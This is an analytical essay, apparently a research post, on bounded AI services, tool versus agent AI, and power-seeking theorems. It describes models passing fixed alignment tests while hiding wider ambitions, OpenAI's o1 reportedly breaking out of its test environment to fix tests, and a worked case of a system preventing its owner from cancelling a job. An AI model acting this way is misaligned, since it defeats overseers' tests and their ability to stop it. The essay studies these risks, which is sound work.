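where G is the system's goal and I its intelligence. Once we know what the developers wanted and how they went about it, learning how intelligent the result is tells us nothing more about its goal. A comment under the post *Beliefs are chosen to serve goals* suggests putting the whole question in these terms, as the probability of a set of values given the environment and the conditions of development. The commenter's example is a world that consists of nothing but a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate or betray each other. In that world, the commenter thinks, agents would converge on valuing cooperation. What makes them converge is the game they are in.

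This differs from the theories that Armstrong set out to refute. He cites one writer who builds on a philosophical argument that every agent must respect other agents' rights to freedom and well-being, and another who thinks that certain moralities attract any AI that starts with a few mild constraints. In theories like these, the nature of agency or morality produces the convergence, so a designer who wanted a ruthless AI would struggle to build one. In Arepo's scenario, a designer who didn't want a bounded service would build something else. The scenario doesn't need a law connecting intelligence to motivation, though Arepo thinks somebody could yet discover one, since the laws of physics would also have looked improbable before anyone found them.

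This scenario requires developers to keep choosing bounded services and to keep control over which systems survive. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* doubts that they would keep that control. A paperclip maximiser has to preserve its concept of a paperclip whenever it revises its understanding of physics, and has to refuse changes that would make it more adaptable. According to the essay, rivals that value capability for its own sake avoid these constraints and therefore tend to win. If systems built for small tasks have the same disadvantage, the share of bounded systems will fall as AI becomes more capable.

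Drexler also describes a kind of evolution in which developers do the selecting. They keep, modify or discard training algorithms based on how well they perform and how promising they look. While developers hold this power, a service that spent its budget on its own growth would probably lose out. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* suggests that the same process could leave only friendly systems, if AI improves very slowly and people delete any system that tries to do something misaligned. The commenter acknowledges that this works only if the systems can't deceive the people deleting them.

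Another commenter, under the essay on selection pressure, doubts that the most intelligent competitors must win. Ants thrive because they fit their surroundings, and small programs that copy themselves quickly and with few resources might beat much cleverer ones. The essay's author replies that ants are not competing with us to rule the universe, and that if they were, we could change their environment faster than they could adapt. This is a good answer to the question of who ends up in control. But ants are still extremely numerous, so systems with small goals could remain the great majority while having little influence over what happens.

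Even developers who want to keep their systems bounded might struggle to do so. In a post for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Westover and Khandelwal compare an aligned AI to a pot that stays warm only while the burner is on, because developers have to keep selecting for good behaviour. They conjecture that this selection can stop working, and that models drift away from alignment even while developers select for apparent alignment, if the measures used are fixed and unreliable. For example, developers might test every new version of a service for signs of wider ambitions, always with the same questions. Versions that had learned to give the right answers would pass even if they had such ambitions.

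All this fits Arepo's remark that convergence might be strong at first and much weaker later. He takes comfort from the head start that friendly AI would have, but that lead is less reassuring with bounded services. A general optimiser that cared about people would have its own reasons to use its lead against a dangerous newcomer, whereas a translation service would finish its translation and stop. Services could protect people only if somebody asked them to, so the head start would help only if people used it for that purpose.

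### Would it count as convergence for Armstrong?

Bounded services would not meet Armstrong's stricter definition, under which all human-designed superintelligences would have one of a small set of goals. Making bounded services the default would still allow exceptions, so superintelligences might not all fit the pattern, and there would be at least as many goals as jobs that people want done. A default also wouldn't make any category of goals impossible, so Armstrong's weaker claim of incompleteness wouldn't follow either.

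He also asks why AIs' goals should converge if designers fail to give them the goals they intended. Accidents and faulty programming might just as well produce a wider range of goals. Bounded services avoid this problem while designers succeed in limiting their goals, but not when designers fail. A designer who aims for "translate this contract" and misses has no particular reason to expect the mistake to produce another small goal.

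### Does a service have motivations at all?

Drexler points out that many intelligent systems, such as those that prove theorems, translate books or run a series of design optimisations, are not agents in any ordinary sense. Bostrom thinks an agent might not have a set of motivations unless they are built into the way it makes decisions. By that standard, a translation system that turns each input into an output might have none. If a translation gets lost on the way to the client, the system does nothing about it. A coding assistant that keeps trying until the tests pass is a much better candidate for having motivations, and it also meets Armstrong's rough test of reaching similar outcomes from very different starting points.

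So a world of bounded services might contain a lot of intelligence and little motivation. Suppose that 95 of 100 highly intelligent systems are bounded, and that 80 of those 95 have no motivations. Only 20 systems then have motivations, and 15 of those, or 75%, have bounded ones. The uncertainty about what they want rises from 3.29 bits to 3.81. The world is no more dangerous than when we counted all 100 systems, and it may be safer, but its motivations are harder to predict.

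People who find bounded services reassuring might do better to argue that many of these services would have no motivations to worry about. Unlike a claim about convergence, that argument doesn't depend on how the few real agents turn out.

### Can designers set the goal separately?

So far the argument has treated a system's goal as something designers can choose without affecting the rest of the system. Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, disputes this in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She rejects two opposite views. The first is a strong form of orthogonality, which she takes from Yudkowsky: there is no extra difficulty in having an intelligent agent pursue a goal, beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. She reads it as a claim about the length of a program:

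length of agent ≈ length of intelligence + length of goal + constant

The second, which she calls diagonality, is the view that final goals converge to a single point as intelligence increases. Taylor thinks the truth lies between the two, with greater intelligence tending to change what an agent values but not bringing all agents to the same values.

One of her arguments is about consistency. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples, and will pay a penny for each swap it likes. A trader can keep offering it these swaps in turn, taking a penny each time, until it has no money left. Very intelligent agents tend to avoid this kind of exploitation, so their preferences should become more consistent. This connects intelligence to values, though agents with perfectly consistent preferences can still want very different things.

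Taylor also argues that a system's goals depend on its picture of what exists. A more intelligent system has a more realistic picture, which its old goals may not fit. She thinks paperclips make most sense as a goal at roughly human intelligence and look less natural as intelligence rises above that. She knows of no satisfactory way to carry old values into a new picture, but says she would change her mind if somebody found one.

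Another argument is that from the outside we can't always tell an agent's beliefs from its values. Suppose a shop's AI is choosing what to stock and puts the chance of rain at 1/3. Umbrellas are worth 90 to it if it rains and nothing otherwise, while sunglasses are worth 60 if it stays dry and nothing otherwise. The expected values are 30 for umbrellas and 40 for sunglasses, so it stocks sunglasses. If we double the weight it gives to rain relative to dry weather, the chance of rain becomes 1/2. If we also halve the value of everything that happens in the rain, the expected values become 22.5 and 30. Both have shrunk by a quarter, so it still stocks sunglasses. Taylor shows algebraically that a matching change in values can always cancel such a change in beliefs.

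Making a bounded service more intelligent could remove the limit on what it does, even if its developers don't change its values. Imagine two AI translators that both stop when they deliver the text. One places no value on anything that happens afterwards. The other values the distant future but believes it can do nothing about it. They behave identically, so a developer who watched only their behaviour would call both of them bounded. If the developer then gave them a better understanding of the world, the second might discover that it could affect the future after all, and its behaviour would change.

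One commenter objected that the weaker form of orthogonality survives, because for any coherent goal that fits reality closely, some path of learning should still lead to an arbitrarily intelligent agent with that goal. This seems right, but Taylor mainly attacks the strong form, and she isn't very precise about it. She guesses that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, or almost diagonal, but says it is unclear what question she is answering. The commenter's guess, also not based on measurement, was closer to 60 degrees.

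Her argument is also strongest for an agent that becomes more intelligent while trying to keep its goals. Drexler's services mostly don't do that. Developers train a version, freeze it, and later replace it with a new one and assign the task again, so there are no old values to carry over. The new version might understand the task differently, but the developers could test it before release.

If Taylor is right, an AI's goals depend partly on its intelligence and not only on its developers. But her argument does not imply that intelligence would keep those goals small, and it might expand them. She observes that people who think hard about what they value tend to notice symmetries and adjust their values to respect them. In humans, such reasoning has often extended concern from neighbours to strangers and from the present to the future. A system that cared about finishing today's job well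 could similarly conclude that tomorrow's job matters just as much.

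## Are bounded services what developers build by default?

Arepo's scenario depends on the factual claim that developers build AI for limited tasks unless they make a special effort to do otherwise. The claim could be about the products they sell, the design of the models inside those products, or what they train the models to aim for. In 2019 there was little need to separate these, because a translation app contained a translation model, which engineers had trained to translate. Today the model inside a translation app may also be able to write software and explain a tax form, so the claim can be true of the product but false of the model.

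### Tool AI

In 2012, well before Drexler's report, Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, for assuming that advanced AI must be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces his argument. His main example is Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the driver the best one. If she dislikes it, she can ask for another. Whether she follows the advice makes no difference to the program, so it has no incentive to trick her.

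Karnofsky calls this a tool, and thinks a tool and an agent can share most of their code. Both first work out which action would do best on some measure, given their data. The tool then displays that action, with its likely results and the alternatives, while the agent carries it out. IBM's quiz program Watson acted as an agent when it competed on television, but it could just as easily have shown a list of possible answers with a score for each.

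He argued that tools should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do more or less any intellectual task that people can. He said that practically all software could already run this way, and that software kept overtaking people in new areas. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence always involves listing possible actions and scoring them before doing any of them. If so, a programmer can leave out the step that carries out an action. He thought a tool could even help improve AI, in a process that stopped after a set number of rounds and delivered a better tool. Drexler later proposed something similar.

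Yudkowsky had objected in an earlier essay that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to find a few good answers among a vast number of bad ones. Karnofsky replied that ordinary software does powerful searches without acting on the results. In *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, Yudkowsky called the proposed systems "non-self-modifying planning Oracles". Such a tool still makes plans, and a person who can't follow a plan can't usefully approve it. One commenter under Karnofsky's argument imagined a user pressing Enter to carry out a program's plan for peace on earth, with only crickets left two years later.

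Other commenters thought that people would build agents even if there were alternatives, since tools can help build them. One compared agents to the atomic bomb, and another replied that, as far as anybody knows, nobody has built a cobalt bomb. Karnofsky had considered a possible race for power. He said that a programmer reckless enough to release an untested agent would also ignore safety theory, so the right response was to use security to stop such people. That may be good advice, but it implies that the default might not last.

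A tool needs a person to carry out the action, but a bounded service may do all of a limited job itself. A self-driving car is therefore a bounded service but not a tool. Showing that agents will replace tools would not show that anyone will build an AI with unlimited goals.

### The pressure to let AI act

The best-known argument that tools will give way is Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by a pseudonymous writer on technology and statistics. Part of it is economic. If a person has to approve every decision, the whole process can only go so fast. Let h be the share of the time that the person takes, and suppose the machine's part becomes s times faster. Then the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

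1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

This is Amdahl's law, which engineers use to work out how much a faster component will speed up the whole system. Suppose a trade takes ten seconds, five for the program and five for the person checking it. If the program becomes ten times faster, the trade still takes 5.5 seconds, and the person's check accounts for 91% of that. Even an infinitely fast program would only double the speed. So the better the AI gets, the more a company gains by removing the person.

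The person may also stop being useful. In "advanced chess", where people and programs team up, strong players at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later they mostly chose among moves that the program suggested. By about 2007, according to Gwern, human errors increasingly decided games, including clicks on the wrong square, and people now mainly prepare the openings. He adds that customers want results rather than advice, as when someone using Google Maps would prefer to arrive without driving.

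Drexler accepts much of this, since he expects AI to take over immediate decisions where speed matters. The examples all concern removing a person from a limited job, and a chess program that runs without human help still only plays chess. Gwern also says that law and the fear of rare disasters may slow the change, though he expects the pressure to remain.

His other argument is that agents will be more intelligent. A system that can choose what to learn from, how long to think and which experiment to run next should learn faster than one that takes whatever data it gets. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 tests to divide among ten possible drugs. It will learn much more about the promising drugs if it drops the clear failures early than if it gives every drug 100 tests.

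Gwern also gives a short proof. An agent can choose to only answer questions, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool if it has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof is correct, but it compares the best possible systems and ignores the harm that mistakes can do. Most companies don't give every employee the bank password, even though the same reasoning implies that an employee with the password is at least as useful as one without it.

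Gwern also uses the word "agent" very broadly in this essay. He counts attention, a mechanism that lets a neural network concentrate on some parts of its input, among the actions that make AI more intelligent. A translation model that concentrates on an ambiguous word is making a choice in this sense, but the choice affects only the translation. A lot of what he calls agency would fit inside one of Drexler's services. He may well be right that agents will beat tools, but that would not rule out Drexler's claim that services will win.

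### Would one agent outperform the services?

Critics of Drexler's report worried instead that many separate services would be worse than one general system. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in an influential summary of it on the forum LessWrong. He agreed that services would probably come first, since systems built from separate parts tend to work sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build one. He based this on the recent history of deep learning. In computer vision and language processing, one network trained on the whole task had beaten systems in which engineers designed each stage, and the same seemed to be happening in robotics.

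Shah's definition of a service includes some agents, such as a reinforcement learning agent that works in episodes that end after a set time. This breadth makes the services model easier to defend, but it also means that a world of services might contain many agents.

Drexler hoped people would have time to use very capable services to build defences before general agents arrived. In the comments, Wei Dai, a researcher and programmer, said he thought somebody would combine the services into an agent, or use them to design one, as soon as they could, particularly if being first might bring enormous power. He also pointed out that a general-purpose system could replace many narrow services, which would itself end the reliance on them.

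Shah replied that Drexler would probably deny that an agent could do much more than the services combined. Dai answered that Drexler would then have had no need to discuss special defences against agents at such length. Shah's best argument for a delay was that every existing technique produced systems that optimise over a limited period, and it was unclear how to use those techniques to build anything else. Dai asked why that problem should take longer to solve than the other problems blocking Drexler's services. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that it was harder but admitted that he didn't really know why. So even for people who found the forecast convincing, a fairly important part of it rested on an intuition.

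In *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) explained the appeal of AI services by comparing them to machines. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun. He wrote that Google Translate and the Go program AlphaGo were likewise different AIs, and that there was no reason to write one AI that did both jobs. But developers soon found a very good reason to put many abilities into one model.

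Alexander's own doubts have held up better. One was that some tasks seem to need general common sense, such as planning a defence against nuclear attack, where there are few past examples to learn from. Drexler had answered that a system with broad knowledge and the ability to learn on the job could still be a service. Alexander also wondered whether agents might be easier to train than services, for example by letting systems teach themselves in simulated worlds. Designers might then produce agents without noticing, or without minding. He also asked whether thinking can be separated from agency at all, since intelligent people constantly decide what to read next and whose advice to ask.

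Alexander expected pressure to build full agents eventually, because they would work better. A paperclip planner built with 2019 technology would study past attempts to get paperclips and give its owner a plan for making them 10% more effectively. A true paperclip maximiser would do far more. Alexander wrote that he didn't understand why Drexler disagreed about this pressure. Presumably Drexler would compare the maximiser with all the services that a paperclip company could hire, which is a much fairer comparison. But the company would still have to coordinate those services, and an agent that did this could be worth paying for.

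Soares put the objection as a dilemma in 2022. He expects developers who split AI into separate services either to lose what is central to intelligence, leaving the services too weak to matter, or to end up with enough general intelligence inside one service to bring back the whole alignment problem. He also thinks that less restricted systems would advance faster and end the world before people with limited services could prevent it. He warns that he may be misrepresenting Drexler, and he presents the dilemma as a glimpse of his thinking rather than a full argument.

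The first half of the dilemma assumes that dividing up tasks means dividing up intelligence, which Drexler denies. His example is a translation system that knows about chemistry and history but only translates. The second half describes what happened better, because developers did put a great deal of general ability into single models. Whether the alignment problem comes with that ability depends on what training puts inside a model, and giving the model a narrow task doesn't settle that.

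### One model, many services

In 2023, Drexler looked back at his report and wrote that he had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but that language models had shown that one general technology could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He still thought his framework fitted, because developers adapt a general model to particular jobs through further training and instructions, and starting with a general model makes this easier.

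But he now thought that language models had considerably weakened one of his 2019 arguments, though they had not refuted it. He had argued that a general agent would be very complicated because it would have to fit a huge range of different abilities into one system. He also thought that general agents might be easier to achieve than he had supposed, though he still knew of no persuasive reason to want them.

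The economics explain why his original picture failed. Suppose that training a system from scratch costs c for each of n tasks. A foundation model costs F to train once, and adapting it to each task costs a. The foundation model is cheaper when F + na is less than nc, or

n > F / (c − a)

If c is £10 million, F is £500 million and a is £100,000, the foundation model is cheaper once there are at least 51 tasks. For 1,000 tasks, separate systems would cost £10 billion and the foundation model £600 million. In 2018, when training was cheap, a company could sensibly train a new system for each job. As training costs rose, doing so became very wasteful.

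A 2023 revision of Drexler's model puts foundation models at its centre. It concludes that a few firms supply the general ability on which everyone else's services depend, because few companies can afford to train the best models. It also concludes that a flaw in one of these models can reach thousands of services that users see as unrelated, and that automation may arrive suddenly, since each new task costs very little once the general model exists.

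Running costs still favour specialised systems for common tasks. If a general model costs 1p to translate a page and a smaller one costs 0.1p, a company that spends £1,000 making the smaller model recovers its money after about 111,000 pages. A busy translation service would reach that number quickly. A law firm that needs one unusual contract would use the general model. We should therefore expect narrow models to do routine work and general ones to handle whatever is rare or difficult. The general models probably matter more for safety, because unfamiliar problems call for the broadest abilities and people have the least experience to check the answers against.

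### What "agentic" work looks like

Drexler still thinks that developments in AI support his view. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World* (2026), he says that systems with several components now dominate AI, and that so-called agentic workflows organise work on tasks rather than pursue goals of their own. He compares them to the institutions that send spacecraft to the Moon, which divide up the work much as the services that design a bridge would. No single person understands or controls the whole project.

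His evidence that AI is already moving this way is thin. A footnote cites Berkeley AI Research, which observed in February 2024 that the best results increasingly came from systems with several components. The footnote's other sources are his own essays. The Berkeley observation is old evidence for a claim about 2026, and it concerns how developers assemble a system, which doesn't show whether the system's goals have limits. For example, the owner of an AI that combines a planner, a memory and a web browser could still tell it to make as much money as possible.

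*Framework for a Hypercapable World* is mainly about what people could choose to build. Drexler says he is describing options, not making predictions, and he allows that people may develop unified agents. But he holds that high capability doesn't require them and that steering AI wouldn't mean fighting a basic drive. Both claims could be true even if every large developer decided to build a general agent next year.

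His point about tasks is stronger. He writes that finishing an assignment on time and on budget isn't an open-ended objective, and this applies to long assignments as well as short ones. An agent that spends a week rewriting an accounting program is doing much more than one that corrects a spelling mistake, but both have a point at which they should stop. Measurements of how long a task AI can complete therefore tell us about ability and say little about scope. The instruction matters more than the duration, as some invented assignments show:

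| Assignment | When the work ends | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Translate this contract | When the client has the text | The system can only return text |
| Fix this bug | When the tests pass or the budget runs out | The files and tools that the owner allows |
| Keep this website running | When the owner cancels the job | Permissions and a spending cap |
| Make as much money as possible | Never | Whatever other people can prevent |

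The third assignment is an ordinary thing for a business to want, and each repair is a small job, but the assignment as a whole has no end. A bounded service delivers its result in limited time, so this assignment doesn't strictly qualify unless somebody renews it every week. Businesses have many standing jobs like this, such as answering customers and watching for fraud. As AI gets better at working unsupervised, companies will presumably hand over more of them, and the limits will then come more from permissions and budgets than from the task itself.

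Developers certainly want agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that AI companies are trying to make their systems agentic because it makes business sense and customers want it. It adds that engineers can't get docile tools just by wishing for them, since training a system to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1 model, which broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests.

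This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that AI will stay in Karnofsky's tool mode, but its implications for bounded services are more ambiguous. On this account, o1 exceeded its permitted means in order to finish the task people had set. Its goal may have been limited, but the limit on how it could pursue that goal failed. A bounded service needs both limits, because Drexler's definition of an ordinary task includes restrictions on resources and side effects.

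### What developers want their models to want

The products a company sells don't necessarily show what it trains its models to aim for, so developers' stated aims are useful evidence. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company's models should behave, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. The company's mission is to benefit humanity, but it says this is "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". It wants them to follow a chain of command, in which they take instructions from OpenAI, from the developers who build products with the model, and from users. When instructions conflict, the models should follow the one with more authority.

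An OpenAI model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without first making the user justify the idea, but it should refuse to help with a bomb because OpenAI's safety rules outrank the user's request. OpenAI says it does not let models decide which requests are good for society because training them to do so would mean settling moral questions for an enormous number of people.

The Model Spec also covers tasks in which a model has to fill in details itself. It tells the model to avoid irreversible actions, keep its actions in proportion to the objective, and avoid bad surprises for people. These rules resemble the penalty for off-task effects in Drexler's account of optimisation, except that the model has to weigh them by judgement instead of a numerical formula. OpenAI also expects trust in more autonomous systems to depend on broader dispositions, including respect for the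 limits of their autonomy and sound reasoning about human values.

This is fairly close to a bounded service, but it limits the model's authority more than the size of its task. The model should have no grand project of its own, though someone with the authority to do so can give it a large task.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has taken a different approach. It publishes a constitution that describes Claude as a character with values, and it hopes that good behaviour will come from those values as well as from instructions. A translation service with such a character would still stop when the translation was done, but it would bring the same values, such as honesty or concern for people, to every other job. So developers can deliberately give a model motivations that extend beyond its bounded tasks. This may be an advantage if the values are good, for instance when a client asks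 for something harmful that no rule mentions, but if training gets them slightly wrong, the error could affect everything the model does.

Both documents describe aims, and a company that intends to limit a model's goals is still some way from being sure that it has. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, which it usually writes to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead. Training may lag behind the text, accidentally teach something inconsistent with it, or leave unusual situations uncovered. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI has released compliance tests and reports broad improvement from one model to the next, though a little of that comes from judging older models by newer rules.

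Some researchers want to avoid agents altogether. In 2025 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed "Scientist AI", a system that would explain what it observes and answer questions, with a stated degree of uncertainty, but would not act in the world. It resembles Karnofsky's tool, but they would build the restriction into the training, whereas Karnofsky relied on leaving out a final step. They also suggested using it to check what agents propose to do. They presented Scientist AI as an alternative to the agents that large developers are building, and they would have had little reason to do so if those developers already built non-agentic AI by default.

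### Which default survives?

The claim that developers build bounded services by default holds up better for products than for models. Most people who use AI want a particular task done, and companies sell them services for that task. These services are becoming less bounded, because customers also want ongoing jobs done with less supervision. The claim has failed for models, since developers build broad models first and narrow them afterwards, which is nearly the reverse of what Drexler expected.

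Whether developers aim to train bounded services depends on which limit matters. OpenAI's stated aim rules out a model with a private plan for the world, so it counts against general optimisers, but it doesn't require every task to be small. Anthropic's aim is further from Drexler's model because Anthropic aims to give Claude values that apply beyond the current task.

The default is also much easier to abandon than it was in 2019. A translation system was then limited largely by what it could do, and getting it to run a company would have taken a new research project. With a foundation model, many of the limits come from instructions, permissions and spending caps, which may take an afternoon to change. When Drexler reviewed his report, he noted that the same language model could pursue a limited goal or propose a plan for world conquest, depending on the prompt. Developers may go on providing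 bounded services almost all of the time, but other people could easily turn the underlying systems to unlimited goals.

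## Does a limited task remove the reasons to seek survival, resources and control?

A company might have something to fear even from an AI system that wants only to complete a limited task. An AI translator, for example, can't finish a contract after somebody has switched it off, so Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, that many different goals call for the same means, seems to apply to it too. Drexler, however, thinks that limited tasks mostly escape the thesis.

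### Why a short task gives little reason to seek power

Bostrom claims only that the thesis holds for a wide range of goals, and Drexler starts from Bostrom's assumption that those goals concern the future. Bostrom's case for self-preservation begins with an agent whose goal "extends some way into the future", since that agent can do more for its goal if it still exists later. Drexler concludes that the thesis covers goals of indefinite scope and duration, and that many goals are more limited. Google's translation system, for example, has no goal beyond the sentence it is translating.

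An AI translator with a contract due in ten minutes benefits from staying switched on only for those ten minutes. Inventing a better computer chip would make it faster, but not by the deadline. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow gives a similar example of an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk from the shop as soon as possible. Stopping to improve her own mind or hoard resources would delay the milk.

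Drexler's other premise is that practical tasks either have limits already or can easily be given limits. He includes the tasks that keep an economy of services running, such as asking users what they want, choosing systems for a job, supplying those systems with computing power and replacing them with better versions. Each of these tasks has to finish without undue cost or delay. If both premises are right, a system that pursued power during an ordinary task would be wasting resources, and developers could train it not to.

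An invented example shows how much the length of a task matters. A system does one unit of work per step. Alternatively, it could spend 100 steps gaining resources, such as extra computers, and then do two units per step. For a task with W units of work, the times are:

- without the extra resources: W steps
- with them: 100 + W/2 steps

If gaining resources takes 100 steps and doubles the speed of the work, it saves time only on tasks that would otherwise take more than 200 steps. With this detour, a 50-step task would take 125 steps and a 1,000-step task would take 600. More generally, a detour that takes k steps and makes the work m times faster saves time only if the task would otherwise take more than km/(m − 1) steps. Even infinitely fast computers would not save time on a 90-step task if they took 100 steps to get.

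This supports Drexler, but the threshold depends on k as well as on the task, and a more capable system may be able to gain resources faster. If it could double its speed in one step, doing so would save time on any task longer than two steps. Gallow objects to the idea that gaining power has fewer downsides for more intelligent agents. He argues that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, and we can't assume we know what an alien intelligence doesn't want. His objection is fair when we know nothing about the agent's goals, but here we know that the system wants to finish sooner, so time spent gaining resources is a downside that greater ability can reduce. Short deadlines therefore offer less protection as AI gets better at acquiring resources.

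Limiting a system's task does not remove its reason to acquire resources if the task has no deadline. If its job is to keep a website running until further notice, there is no upper limit on the work it may have to do, so almost any investment in extra capacity will eventually return more than it uses.

Drexler's argument implies that a system with a ten-minute task has no reason to survive beyond the task, but the system still has some reason to avoid interruption during those ten minutes. Bostrom points out that software agents can make exact copies of themselves, so they need not care much about any particular copy's survival. If the owner switches off one translator and another finishes the contract, the first one's goal is still achieved. The service's own survival therefore matters to its goal only if nothing else will finish the task.

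### The best possible game of chess

Drexler repeats an example that the computer scientist Marvin Minsky gave in conversation in about 1990. Suppose a system's goal is to play the best possible game of chess. Although the goal is narrow and the game will end, the system could always play slightly better with more machinery, so it has a reason to convert everything it can reach into chess-playing machinery.

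The word "best" causes the trouble, because there is no point at which a system has obviously played the best possible chess. A system can finish translating a sentence, but telling it to "translate this as well as possible" would cause the same trouble.

A goal with a definite finish can also cause it, because the system may never be certain that it has finished properly. Suppose a system has translated a contract, and there is a 1% chance that the translation contains a serious error. Each time the system checks its work, it halves that chance. The first check reduces the risk by 0.5 percentage points, the second by 0.25, and the nth by 1/2ⁿ. If checking has no downside for the system, it never stops, because every check lowers the risk. After 20 checks the chance of an error is about one in 105 million, and the system would still have a reason to check again.

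Now suppose that each check costs 0.2% of the task's value, and that a serious error makes the translation worthless.

| Checks | Chance of an error | Cost of checking | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 0.4% | 0.65% |
| 3 | 0.125% | 0.6% | 0.725% |
| 4 | 0.0625% | 0.8% | 0.8625% |

The system stops after two checks, since a third would incur a penalty of 0.2% and gain only 0.125%. Even if the penalty were a million times smaller, the system would stop after 22 checks, because each check gains only half as much as the one before. A task whose returns diminish more slowly would need a larger penalty.

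Penalising the system for effort doesn't stop it from interfering with people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the owner will cancel the job halfway through, and that the system could prevent this with effort that carries a penalty of 0.2% of the task's value. If its only goal is to complete the translation, preventing the cancellation leaves it 0.8% better off. It would do so even if the job lasted five minutes. The developers have to forbid this kind of interference, add a further penalty of more than 0.8% for it, or define the task so that a cancelled job doesn't count as a failure.

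The price also has to cover other people's property. If the system pays for its own computers but can use somebody else's for nothing, it again has a reason to keep checking forever. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) discusses an early formal model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that illustrates this problem. The model divides the universe into regions, and an agent moves resources between them to get the highest total value by some final date. The agent will drain any region it is indifferent to if the resources are worth more to it somewhere else. A service that cares only about its task is indifferent to nearly every region, so in this model its narrowness makes it more willing to take resources, despite the final date.

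Thorstad replies that the agent's designers choose how much each region matters. If they give a high weight to the region where people live, the agent will move resources into it. For a service, they could get a similar result by penalising it for whatever it takes from others. Drexler can make the same reply to Minsky, since Drexler's description of an ordinary task limits resources and side effects as well as the result. But if developers limit only the result, the system could have as much reason to acquire machinery as Minsky's chess player.

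### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove mathematically that intelligent agents tend to seek power. The best-known attempt is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a fixed number of states, receives a reward in each one and acts so as to collect the most reward over time. A number γ, between 0 and 1, determines how much later rewards count, and an agent with γ close to 1 is very patient. They define the power of a state s as

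POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s, and E is the average over the goals the agent might have. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. Roughly, a state has a lot of power if an agent could do well from it whatever its goal was.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that a state with more options has at least as much power for most reward functions, and that moving towards more options tends to be the best choice. "Most" here means most of the possible ways to shuffle any given set of rewards among the states. An agent that has been shut down has only one option, staying shut down, so most shuffles favour avoiding shutdown.

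A simplified example shows where the result comes from. An agent can either shut down or go through a doorway into a room, where it can stay in any of three places. Every ordering of the rewards is equally likely. A very patient agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it chooses shutdown only if being off has the highest of four rewards, which happens a quarter of the time. An agent that cares only about the next step compares being off with standing in the doorway, so it chooses shutdown half the time. The bias against shutdown comes from caring about what happens later, as Drexler's condition would lead us to expect.

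Developers can remove the bias by choosing the right reward. If a translator receives its whole reward when it delivers the text, and every later state is worth the same to it, it has no reason to prefer being on to being off after delivery. Rewards like this are a tiny minority of all possible rewards, but developers don't pick rewards at random, just as Byrnes said they don't pick algorithms at random. Thorstad likewise objects that the theorems assume almost nothing about designers.

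The theorems also prove less than people sometimes claim. Thorstad points out that Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, but only conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. An appendix to *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* shows that an action leading to a state with more power isn't always more likely to be the best one.

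Thorstad also objects more broadly that a thing can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An argument that AI would disempower humanity would have to show that it would want power enough to override everything else it cared about. Thorstad (2026) concludes in a later paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, that none of the leading defences of instrumental convergence establishes a version of the thesis strong enough to show this.

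This criticism is convincing for agents with many values but much less reassuring for a bounded service. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because he has other values, and a system whose only goal is to finish its translation has none. Developers would have to give it some or limit what it can do. A service with a narrow goal therefore relies more on limits to its resources and side effects than a system whose values include people's welfare in general does.

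Gallow examines the convergence thesis by assuming that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, an assumption that favours the pessimists. He proves that when the AI has only two choices, with different expected consequences, its desires are equally likely to favour either. With three or more choices, some become more likely than others. He finds that the AI will tend to leave less to chance, to preserve its current desires and to choose acts that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, better technology or resources.

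The bias against chance depends on how widely an act spreads its possible outcomes. If P(w) is the probability that the act leads to outcome w, Gallow measures its certainty as

‖P‖ = √(Σ P(w)²)

An act with one sure outcome scores 1, one with two equally likely outcomes scores about 0.71, and one with four scores 0.5. When an act could lead to many outcomes, the good and bad ones tend to average out, so it is rarely the best choice or the worst. The effect can be small. In one example, Sia's chances of choosing each of three acts are about 38%, 33% and 29%. The effect also doesn't clearly favour power, because Sia may be unable to predict what she would do after improving her own mind, so improving it could leave more to chance.

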